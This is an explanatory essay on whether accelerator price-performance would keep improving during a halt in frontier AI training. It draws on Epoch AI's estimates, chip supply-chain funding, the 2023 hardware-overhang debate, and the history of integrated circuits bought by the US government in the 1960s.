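# Whether chip price-performance keeps improving when frontier AI training is halted

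## What chip price-performance is and how a new chip generation gets funded

A chip's price-performance is the amount of computing it provides per dollar of its price. It has risen quickly for accelerators, the chips built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. AI developers use accelerators to train new models and to answer requests with trained ones, which is called inference. When price-performance rises, a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model.

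Since 2023, many researchers have called for a halt to training frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A common objection is that if chips kept getting cheaper during the halt, developers could afford much larger training runs at its end than at its start, and might make the jump all at once. Writers on AI policy call this newly affordable computing power a hardware overhang. The objection depends on chips improving at much the same pace with or without AI customers. They might not, because new chips cost a great deal to develop and AI companies now supply much of the money.

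Whether chip price-performance keeps improving depends on the kind of halt. A training-only halt stops the training of new frontier models but leaves existing models in use, so companies still need chips for inference. A full halt also removes most of the demand for running AI models. Governments could go further and limit how many accelerators companies may make or sell, or how powerful these may be, in which case the law itself could slow chip progress. The dispute about overhang is mainly about the first two kinds of halt, which allow better chips but leave it unclear how many people would still pay for them.

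### Measuring it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates price-performance from sales. For each quarter it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the money that buyers spent on them:

price-performance = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The index *i* runs over 24 chip models from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Performance is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it works on.

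Bit width is the number of bits a chip uses to store a number, which can be 32, 16, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less work to process, and Epoch AI notes in its hardware database that developers have been moving towards them. The formula gives a chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second the same score as one that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations. Without that correction, the switch to shorter numbers would look like an increase in chip speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a popular rule of thumb for the progress of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), for mixing 16-bit figures with 4-bit ones. The resulting growth estimate is nearly double the paper's own.

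The last quarter of 2025 shows how the weighting works. Buyers spent about $60 billion, including $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which delivered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, the company's main accelerator of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price. They spent another $15.5 billion on the GB200, which delivered 1.76 times as much. Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.88 times as much, but it barely moved the average because buyers spent only $1.6 billion on it. The weighted average was about 2.3, compared with about 0.9 in the first quarter of 2023.

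Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to all twelve quarters and found that the performance a dollar buys grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still showed that figure in November 2026. Twelve quarters is a short period, though, and most of the gain came after mid-2024. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone is only about 40% a year.

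The measure uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' data sheets, but real speed also depends on how quickly memory can supply data to the chip, on the network between chips and on the software. Prices cover the accelerator but not the server around it. For Google and Amazon, which mostly use their own chips, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, so those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. The measure also gives most chips a single price for their whole time on sale, so if sellers sharply cut the prices of existing chips during a halt, it would miss much of the change.

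Epoch AI's older estimate was slower, at around 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). It used the release prices of leading data-centre GPUs, added each GPU's share of the cost of an eight-GPU server, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index instead of consumer prices. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, which is about 32% a year. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or about 40% a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch data for 32-bit operations only, so it leaves out newer chips' performance in the shorter number formats, where they are fastest.

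The newer figure is probably higher more because of what it counts than because it covers only three boom years. Estimates vary with whether they include servers, which number formats they use, and whether they cover every chip sold or only the leading ones. Over a longer period, the newer method also gives roughly 49% a year, with the GB300 of 2025 about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016.

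The choice of rate makes a large difference once it compounds:

| Growth per year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Epoch's older estimate) | 2.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 36% (low end of the newer interval) | 2.5 times | 4.7 times |
| 49% (central estimate) | 3.3 times | 7.3 times |
| 66% (high end) | 4.6 times | 12.6 times |

If a five-year halt had no effect on chip progress, a fixed budget would buy about four to thirteen times as much computing at the end of the halt as at the start. That range is wide even before accounting for how the halt might change the rate of progress.

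### Three ways a dollar comes to buy more

Manufacturers can improve price-performance by fitting more transistors on a piece of silicon or making each one use less power. Designers can arrange the transistors better for AI work. Sellers can also charge less for the same performance, either because they accept a lower profit or because their inputs cost less.

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the growth in speed per chip to specialised design and to manufacturing improvements such as rising transistor counts. Speed per chip doesn't include price, however, and accelerators sell for far more than they cost to produce. Epoch AI estimates in the notes to its chip-sales data that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

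Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, so the effect of a change in profit is easy to work out:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $25,600 at a 75% margin and $12,800 at a 50% margin. Cutting the margin from 75% to 50% therefore doubles price-performance without changing the chip, the same gain as 1.7 years of progress at Epoch's rate.

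Input prices work through the same formula. The H200, an upgraded H100, has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with the H100's 80. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that the H200 costs about $1,000 more to produce, which implies a price about $4,000 higher if Nvidia applies its usual margin to the memory. Sellers can also absorb such costs for a while. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia was honouring old prices while its component costs rose. It expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71% or 72%, and planned new prices for the following fiscal year.

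### From process research to a shipped accelerator

Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which began shipping in 2026, went through the usual steps for a new chip generation, several of which overlap. The work starts at a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia's accelerators are made by TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry. The Next Platform expects Rubin to use a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process (*Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, 2026). The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node.

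TSMC pays for process research out of its current sales, and the research takes years. The company announced its A14 node in 2025 and schedules production for 2028 (TSMC, 2026), so the public part of the work alone takes three years. Research costs much less than the factories. In the third quarter, all of TSMC's operating expenses, including research, came to 7.8% of sales, according to a Chinese transcript of its October 2026 earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). That is about $3.6 billion. Its capital expenditure, which covers factories, tools and buildings, was $13.8 billion in the same quarter.

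TSMC carries that larger bill too. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year. Some lead times appear in the call that 张 transcribed:

- At its second Arizona factory TSMC had finished the building and was installing tools in October 2026. It expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so this last stage alone takes the better part of a year.
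- A newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Tainan should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, some fifteen to twenty months after the announcement. This is for a process that TSMC already runs.
- Tools need ordering well in advance. The chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, described tool supply as tight and said that TSMC plans capacity with toolmakers early, much as customers do with TSMC.

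A new process also takes time to earn much revenue. TSMC's 2-nanometre node entered volume production at the end of 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it accounted for 8% of the company's sales.

Chip designers work in parallel with this. Nvidia put Rubin on its public roadmap in June 2024 and received its first revenue from production shipments in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Design therefore takes more than two years, and probably much longer, since Nvidia had presumably started before the announcement. Nvidia pays for this work from sales of earlier chips. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google makes TPUs largely for its own use, so its design budget depends less directly on selling chips to others.

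The finished silicon then needs memory and packaging. Advanced packaging joins several chips and memory stacks closely enough that they work as one processor. In a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Somala identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, ahead of logic chips. Suppliers build this capacity, but Nvidia increasingly provides money or guarantees. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and billions more for SPIL, both packaging companies. Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, is to raise the capacity reserved for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company might also prepay suppliers so that they expand faster.

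NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the Vera Rubin chips were in full production. Revenue from the chips began months later and reached nearly $20 billion in the first quarter of shipments. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in that quarter. They also have to commit early, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia publishes its roadmaps years ahead because buyers have to coordinate money, land, power and cooling with the arrival of the machines.

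Sales of today's accelerators help fund later generations. Buyers pay Nvidia, which pays TSMC and the memory and packaging companies, and these firms spend part of that money on processes and factories for accelerators due in two to four years.

### Which generations already have money behind them

Nvidia's supply commitments are the best evidence of how far ahead money for new chips is committed. They stood at $390 billion in late October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and Tom's Hardware breaks them down by fiscal year. Nvidia expects $69 billion to fall due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following twelve months, $92 billion in the twelve months after that, and $26 billion later. About 70% of the total falls due before February 2028. The breakdown is by year, not by product, so the commitments can only be matched to particular chips by date.

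| Generation | Planned date | State of the money in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin (Nvidia) | Shipping since 2026 | Design finished, suppliers producing |
| Rubin Ultra (Nvidia) | 2027 | Puts four Rubin chips in a package instead of two; the $203 billion probably serves mainly this and Vera Rubin |
| Feynman (Nvidia) | 2028 | Design presumably under way; some of the $92 billion probably belongs here |
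| A16 (TSMC) | Ready in 2026, volume production in 2027 | Process developed; the pace of production depends on customers |
| A14 (TSMC) | 2028 | Trial production due in 2027; TSMC has begun preparing capacity |
| A13 and A12 (TSMC) | 2029 | Announced in April 2026 as extensions of A14; no capital budget published for the years after 2026 |

A new chip generation can be "funded" in three senses, some more secure than others. A halt could not undo a finished design or a factory already built. Supply commitments are less secure because they are contractual obligations, not money already spent, as Hardwareluxx points out, and a buyer whose market had vanished would try to renegotiate them. Spending plans are the least secure, because TSMC could cut them without breaking any commitment. The company expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, and analysts in a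 Bloomberg survey expected about $75 billion for 2027, but in the call that 张 transcribed, TSMC said it was too early to give a figure.

This suggests that under a halt starting at the end of 2026, Rubin Ultra would be ready roughly on time, even if few people bought it. Feynman would probably follow, perhaps late or in small numbers. The halt would mainly threaten chips from 2029 onward, for which companies have announced manufacturing processes but not yet committed most of the factory money.

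### How lost orders could reach later chips

A loss of orders would probably reduce factory spending first, because it is the largest expense and TSMC can postpone the part it has not yet committed. Even after the research for a node is done, orders determine how quickly production grows. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), TSMC's Kevin Zhang says that the A16 node will be ready in 2026 but that "actual product ramp depends on customers", and the company now lists the node under 2027.

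On that roadmap, TSMC plans a new process every year for phones and personal computers (N2U, A14 and A13) and one every two years for data centres (A16 and A12). The data-centre nodes deliver power through the back of the chip, a design that costs more and mainly suits large AI and scientific processors. If AI orders collapsed, phone makers would still buy A14 chips, but A16 and A12 might have hardly any customers.

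Packaging and memory look even more exposed to a loss of AI demand. TSMC plans for 2028 a package that holds about ten large computing chips and twenty stacks of HBM, which it describes as a response to AI demand. Phones don't need such a package, so without AI buyers TSMC would have little reason to build it, and memory makers would have little reason to expand HBM production. Epoch's measure of price-performance, peak speed per dollar, might then keep rising for a while even as the memory needed to reach that speed fell behind.

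Research and design budgets have more of a cushion. For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia forecast operating expenses of about $11 billion on revenue of about $130 billion. At its expected gross margin, about $15 billion of revenue would cover those expenses, so in principle sales could fall by almost 90% before the company had to cut research to avoid a loss. This calculation is generous, because margins would fall along with sales, Nvidia would still have to settle its supply commitments, and managers usually cut spending before profits disappear. TSMC has a similar cushion and a similar weakness, because depreciation on its new factories continues when orders stop.

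Fewer chip orders would also have two slower effects. Engineers learn to make a process cheaper and more reliable by running it, so a node with fewer orders would probably improve more slowly. If toolmakers sold fewer machines, they would have less money to develop the next ones, which they finance from current sales. TSMC plans to adopt High-NA EUV, the most advanced lithography machines for printing circuits, from 2030, when it expects them to be cost-effective for volume production. If it had fewer factories to equip, it could easily wait longer.

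A full halt could raise price-performance in its first year or two, even as it reduced investment in later generations. Sellers with unsold accelerators would cut their margins, and memory would get cheaper once buyers stopped competing for it. But after accelerator prices fell close to the cost of production, further gains would have to come from better transistors, better designs or cheaper inputs.

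## The argument that a training halt builds up a hardware overhang

In March 2023, about 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate, which he announced in *Debate series* (2023), about whether to push for a pause. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make it safer. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett listed a compute overhang among the foreseeable downsides of even a brief pause.

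The argument goes like this:

1. Developers stop training models above a certain size.
2. Chips keep improving at their old rate, so a dollar buys more computing every year.
3. The halt ends suddenly and completely.
4. Developers can now afford much larger training runs than before, and they start them at once.
5. AI capabilities jump within a short time. Safety researchers and the public get less time to adjust than steady progress would have given them.

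People who made this argument granted that a pause might slightly slow the search for better algorithms, but they thought it wouldn't slow hardware progress at all. Belrose relied on the same assumption for a different objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected a pause to become harder to enforce as training hardware kept getting cheaper and smaller. She also thought competition from countries outside the pause would make the pause hard to lift gradually.

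Jeffrey Heninger sketched the argument as a graph in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He imagined a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. On the graph, capabilities rise steadily, stay flat during the ban and then climb steeply back to the old trend. The overhang is the gap between the flat line and the trend.

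If price-performance improved at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, a fixed budget would buy 22% more computing after a six-month halt, which is hardly enough for a dramatic jump. A halt of several years could bring a much larger gain, but only if companies kept paying for new chips.

### The objection that chips depend on AI demand

Heninger himself doubted that chips would keep up their pace. He pointed out that AI was one of the major markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so he expected restrictions on AI to slow progress in both. In his view, an input can improve as before if the halted technology accounts for only a small fraction of its market. If that fraction is large, the input will probably improve more slowly, and developers will have less catching up to do when the halt ends.

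RobertM (2024) made a similar objection in more detail in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*. He wrote the essay in August 2023 and later published it on LessWrong, the forum he works on as a software engineer at Lightcone Infrastructure. He argued that better AI requires hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure (software tools and enough skilled people working in one place), and that a pause would reduce demand for all of them. He expected companies to spend less on chip research and new production capacity, make fewer chips, and attract fewer people to the field.

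He also argued that developers could not make up all of this quickly afterwards, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. For example, if TSMC postponed a new chip manufacturing process by two years, extra money at the end of a halt could recover only part of the delay. A commenter on the essay similarly wrote that if a large chip factory opened five years late, the industry could not recover the time in the way that software developers could. The commenter therefore preferred a pause on advanced hardware to a pause on training.

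RobertM did not rule out an overhang, but argued that it would make a pause harmful on balance only if developers used it up so quickly that they had less time to study advanced models than if they had never paused. He thought many people who worried about overhang already expected the last stage before superhuman AI to take only a couple of years. For the pause to take away much of that time, developers would have to catch up within months, or a year at most, which he thought unlikely.

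The case for dependence on AI has become stronger since he and Heninger wrote. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* expected AI data-centre chips to bring in up to about half of the chip industry's revenue in 2026. Kumar (2025) went further in a Fortune commentary, *What happens if AI boom fizzles out*, giving the opinion that "If chips are to thrive, AI must grow." Revenue makes the dependence look larger than a count of chips would. AI accelerators are expensive and sell in small numbers, as Deloitte notes, so they use much less than half of the silicon that factories process. Revenue still matters, though, because it pays for research and new factories.

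Some opponents of a pause also expect it to damage the AI industry's finances. In a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, apparently by Leicht himself, the writer accepts that companies could keep running today's models on the computers they already have, but thinks AI's current financial and corporate structure is much less likely to survive. He means this as an argument against pausing, but it is hard to reconcile with the overhang argument, because if the companies that buy accelerators failed, chipmakers would lose the customers who pay for the next generations of chips.

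### Gamers, inference and the supply chain

Several commenters on RobertM's essay defended the overhang argument. One, Logan, objected that Nvidia was also a video-game company, and that games had paid for the development of graphics processors before AI developers wanted them. This is a good reply to the claim that chip progress would stop altogether without AI, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned only $8.2 billion in revenue from games and everything else outside data centres. At its expected gross margin, that would cover a little over half of its planned operating expenses. Nvidia could keep designing chips on that income, but probably fewer, and they would be for gamers.

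Logan's stronger argument is that demand for inference on existing models would keep growing even if developers stopped large training runs. Another commenter expected a pause on training only the largest models to leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because current models were already valuable and companies would keep using and improving them. A third thought robotics would need a lot of hardware even if AI capabilities stopped improving, since manufacturers had not yet applied existing capabilities to robotics.

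These replies fit the kind of halt that most people had in mind, since the 2023 proposals mainly concerned new models above a size threshold. *We're Not Ready* (2023), for example, considers a US moratorium on training runs larger than those behind the leading models at the time. The replies would not work for a full halt. Even under a training-only halt, how many accelerators companies would still buy is an empirical question, and the training pauses of 2026 give some evidence about it.

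The remaining disagreement was about supply. RobertM took the GPU shortage of 2023 as evidence against a sudden jump after a pause, since developers already couldn't get all the hardware they wanted. Logan argued the opposite, that if hardware was holding developers back, three more years of chip progress would let them leap ahead. RobertM answered that Nvidia had expanded cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious still if its largest customers suddenly bought less. Logan suggested instead that the shortage arose because companies can only build so fast, and because Nvidia, with a near-monopoly, profits from producing less than buyers want. The commenter who gave the 90% figure also thought that limited supply chains and expertise held back hardware more than demand did, though he thought demand mattered too.

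Later events support parts of both positions. According to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Jensen Huang said in early 2025 that advanced packaging capacity had quadrupled in less than two years and was still a bottleneck for Nvidia. The market research firm TrendForce projected that TSMC's capacity for its main packaging technology would grow from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to between 120,000 and 130,000 by the end of 2026. Supply was clearly the tighter limit in those years, and a small drop in orders would mostly have shortened the queue. But suppliers would have had little reason to quadruple their capacity if AI companies hadn't wanted to buy the output.

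Capacity also affects the number of chips more directly than it affects price-performance. A supplier that doubles its packaging lines can ship twice as many accelerators of the same design, but price-performance improves only if the larger volume lowers the price or helps pay for a better design. The commenters mostly did not separate the number of chips from price-performance, although a pause could easily affect them differently.

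### The figure of 64 times more computing per dollar

Logan also tried to quantify the overhang. He imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia released three more generations of its top gaming card, the RTX 5090, 6090 and 7090. He said the RTX 4090 was four times better at inference than the 3090 before it. If each new generation repeated that gain, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing at the end of the pause.

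At the rate Epoch measured, the improvement over three years would be 3.3-fold, so Logan's figure is about nineteen times too high by that standard. Even the top of Epoch's interval gives only a 4.6-fold improvement.

Most of the gap comes from timing. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so its gaming generations arrive at least two years apart, and three years cover about one and a half generations. Even if each generation brings a fourfold gain, the gain over three years is only about eightfold (4^1.5 = 8).

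The rest comes mainly from that gain. Logan gave no source for it, and he assumed from a single comparison that every later generation would bring the same gain. The 4090 had an unusual advantage because Nvidia moved from an older Samsung process to a much more advanced one at TSMC, which it can't do with every generation. Among data-centre chips, the GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. If that gain recurred every two years, the three-year total would be 3.6.

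| Assumption | Computing per dollar after three years |
|---|---|
| A generation every year, each four times better | 64 times |
| A generation every two years, each four times better | 8 times |
| A generation every two years, each 2.33 times better | 3.6 times |
| Epoch's measured 49% a year | 3.3 times |

The close match in the last two rows is partly luck, since the GB300 followed the H100 by closer to three years than two.

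Prices also account for some of the difference. Logan compared the speed of two cards and applied the result to a fixed sum of money, which works only if each new card costs the same as the last. The 3090 and 4090 had nearly the same launch price, at $1,499 and $1,599, but the 5090 cost $1,999, or 25% more than the 4090. With that price increase, a fourfold gain in speed would be a 3.2-fold gain in speed per dollar.

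Logan multiplied the 64 by another 64 for better algorithms, arguing that algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware. He then multiplied by 8 because he expected developers' budgets for the largest run to double each year during the pause. The total was about 32,000. The same method with 3.3 for both chips and algorithms gives 3.3 × 3.3 × 8, or about 87. Algorithms may well improve faster than that, but the extra improvement would not be a hardware overhang. RobertM questioned the budget factor, asking whether developers would keep raising their budgets smoothly throughout a pause, and what would happen if it lasted ten years.

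Logan also wrote that the largest runs had grown threefold a year, apparently in cost. With 49% more computing per dollar each year, the computing used in the largest run would grow about 4.5 times a year. A developer that resumed training after three years with its old budget could afford a run 3.3 times larger, which is about ten months' growth at that pace. Cheaper chips alone would therefore recover only a small part of the growth lost in three years. Most of a sudden jump would have to come from bigger budgets, better algorithms or accelerators that companies had bought for inference during the halt and could switch to training.

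Both the 64 and the 3.3 are based on the assumption that the halt has no effect on chip progress. Epoch measured the rate of that progress during a boom in AI spending, so the measurement doesn't show how fast chips would improve if much of that spending stopped.

### Whether developers could use the cheaper chips at once

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman examined what has to happen for cheaper computing to produce a jump in capabilities. He compared two simple models of a developer that pauses its larger training runs. In one, the developer catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves it two years behind. He expected the truth to lie between the two, partly because developers learn from each run how to do a larger one. Extra accelerators can't fully replace that experience. For example, he wrote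 that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

He also asked how the halt would end. Developers could use several years of chip progress at once if the limit on training expired on a fixed date, but not if a government raised it step by step. Chipmakers invest years ahead of sales, so the expected ending matters to them well before it arrives. A halt with a credible end date would give them some reason to keep investing, so it could produce a larger overhang than an open-ended halt of the same length. Heninger doubted that many people would trust such a date. He argued that governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions, and that investors and skilled workers would start to leave the field in the meantime.

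Stein-Perlman described several ways that AI progress funds further progress. New models bring in revenue and attract investors, and developers spend part of that money on more computing. He gave this as a reason to expect that AI progress would not fully catch up after a halt, but the same money eventually reaches Nvidia and TSMC. Existing models would still earn revenue under a training-only halt. That revenue would probably grow more slowly without better models to sell, and chipmakers would plan for less growth.

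He distinguished between stopping training and stopping only deployment, because developers can keep learning from training even when they can't release the results. Under a ban on deployment alone, developers could keep buying accelerators for training but would earn less from customers to pay for them, so their purchases would depend on how long investors were willing to fund them. Stein-Perlman also noted that the overhang argument clearly fails for some ways of slowing AI, such as policies that make computing more expensive. The argument applies most naturally to a limit on the size of training runs.

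### Heninger's search for historical examples

Heninger looked for technologies that had stopped improving for outside reasons and then rapidly caught up. He used the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, and AI Impacts' own Discontinuous Progress Investigation, which has 21 case studies. Most of the database entries track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. He examined several hundred graphs from the two collections for a steady trend followed by a pause and then a quick return to the trend. Where he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

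His closest example was the land speed record. Drivers raised it steadily until 1939, then set no new record until 1947 and made little progress until 1963. The record rose rapidly over the next two years, though it didn't quite reach the earlier trend, and then another pause began. The Second World War had moved industry to more urgent work, including jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car took the record for the first time in 1963.

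Jet engines improved while the record-breaking cars that later used them did not. But those cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines. Air forces and airlines paid for the engines, and their demand didn't depend on record cars. AI developers are among the chip industry's largest customers, so a halt in AI would remove some of the money that pays for chips. The example therefore shows that an overhang can form when other buyers support the input, which is closer to AI's situation in 2012 than in 2026. Heninger added that few people put much money into land speed records. In a more important field, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner.

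Optical cables fit the pattern Heninger was looking for even better. Progress paused because one new generation of cable needed three separate changes to work together, and that generation brought a large improvement when it arrived. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Heninger excluded both cases because no ban or outside event had stopped the work. He also considered alcohol during Prohibition in the United States. An overhang seemed possible there because American industry improved its methods during the ban and producers abroad kept working. He couldn't find usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

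Readers later suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example of an overhang. The great powers built few large warships in those years while aircraft kept improving, and the US Navy then expanded enormously during the Second World War. Heninger looked at total naval tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for none of the other great powers. He decided the data were too unreliable to use. The war is also a simpler explanation for the American expansion.

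Heninger concluded that a pause could produce an overhang, but that nobody should treat this as the most likely result. His search supports that conclusion only moderately. Governments rarely stop an important technology completely and then lift every restriction, so he had few cases where an overhang could have appeared. He also measured whether the halted technology caught up, which can fail to happen even when its inputs improve at full speed. One reader of AI Impacts argued that AI could differ from most of the technologies he studied, because their progress depended on research into the technology itself, while AI progress might depend mainly on computing power. The reader expected computing power to keep getting cheaper even during a pause, but gave no evidence for this, and it is the point that Heninger and RobertM had disputed.

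## Integrated circuits in the 1960s and the theories of demand-pull and technology-push

The chip industry once depended on a single customer even more than it depends on AI companies today. In 1962 the US government bought practically every integrated circuit that American manufacturers shipped. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37%, and the average circuit cost about 95% less. Economists in those years were debating whether customers or scientific advances drive innovation, and their theories lead to very different expectations about how a halt in AI training would affect chip price-performance.

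### The government as first customer

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and their connections in one piece of semiconductor. Before it existed, manufacturers packaged each transistor separately and wired them together, which became expensive and hard to manage as circuits grew. Companies and governments around the world looked for a solution between 1952 and 1959, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Jack Kilby, who had just joined Texas Instruments, made an integrated circuit by hand in September 1958. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young California company, had the same idea and worked out how to manufacture such circuits with Fairchild's planar process. Fairchild filed for a patent in July 1959.

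Neither company had a large order waiting. The first circuits were slow, replaced only a handful of components each, and sold for many times the price of separate transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Military and space engineers accepted the price because the circuits saved weight, space and power. In 1961 Kilby's colleague Harvey Cragon built a demonstration computer for the US Air Force in which 587 integrated circuits replaced 8,500 transistors and other components.

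Two programmes then bought most of the early output. The Air Force used integrated circuits in the guidance computer of Minuteman II, a long-range nuclear missile, and NASA used them in the onboard computer of the Apollo spacecraft. The table combines the economist Richard Nelson's shipment figures, which History of Computer Communications reproduces, with average prices from John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The federal figures include purchases by civilian agencies such as NASA, so the military share was somewhat lower.

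| Year | Shipments ($ million) | To the federal government | To other buyers | Federal share | Average price per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% | $2.33 |

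Prices fell every year while the federal share shrank. The decline averaged about 45% a year from 1962 to 1965 and about 35% a year from 1965 to 1968. These rates probably understate the progress, because later circuits contained more transistors than early ones.

The government's falling share of purchases is weak evidence that chips would keep improving without AI customers, because its purchases rose every year, from $4 million to $115 million. Its share fell only because other customers' purchases rose faster. After 1965 those customers supplied three-quarters of the growth in sales. A halt in AI training, by contrast, might reduce total sales of accelerators.

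Other customers arrived as the price came down. Scientific Data Systems, a computer start-up, shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, while IBM waited until 1969. By November 1965 a Fairchild circuit containing two logic gates cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). The new customers could use almost the same product as the military. In May 1964 Fairchild was offering cheap industrial versions of its military circuits that differed only in their operating temperature range, according to a news item in Electronics (1964). What manufacturers had learned from making missile parts therefore helped them directly in the civilian market. An AI accelerator and a phone chip have less in common, even when they share a manufacturing process.

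History of Computer Communications credits the government's large orders with the steep fall in manufacturing costs and with ending a debate, still sharp in 1963, about whether integrated circuits were the right solution. That is plausible, but the price series can't establish it, because engineers were also improving a very new process and some of the improvement might have come without large orders.

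### What should happen when a large buyer leaves

Demand-pull is the view that expected sales determine how much innovation happens and where. Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for it in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared American patents with investment in railways and other industries, and found that patents on an industry's equipment rose and fell with its purchases of equipment, often after a delay. There were also more patents on equipment for industries that bought more of it. He reasoned that invention takes money and effort, so people put more of both into products they expect to sell.

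Technology-push is the view that innovation follows from advances in science and engineering, regardless of market demand. The early history of the integrated circuit gives some support to both theories. Kilby built his circuit more than two and a half years before President Kennedy announced the moon landing programme, so Apollo can't explain the invention. But hardly anyone bought the circuits until they were needed for the missile and the spacecraft, and mass production followed those orders.

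By the late 1970s many economists thought market demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies behind that view and noted that people often cited them in debates about government policy. Mowery and Rosenberg objected that many of the studies confused demand with need. Demand means how much customers will buy at each price. Needs have no price attached and almost no limit, so a researcher can nearly always find a need that a successful innovation met. Such a need does little to explain the innovation's timing, since people usually had it long before. Mowery and Rosenberg thought an explanation had to include both the market and what science and engineering made possible.

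Their distinction between need and demand fits integrated circuits well. In the 1950s everyone who built complicated electronics needed a better way to connect transistors, but the need alone didn't produce one. After 1959 a solution was available and computer makers still needed it, but at $50 a circuit they had almost no demand for it. The demand came from the government, which was willing to pay that price.

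The two theories lead to different predictions about a halt that removes much of the demand for accelerators. If technology-push alone explained progress, chips would keep improving at their old rate as long as engineers had good ideas left to try. The simplest overhang argument relies on something like this. But it doesn't explain who would pay the engineers, which is a serious gap because the industry has needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

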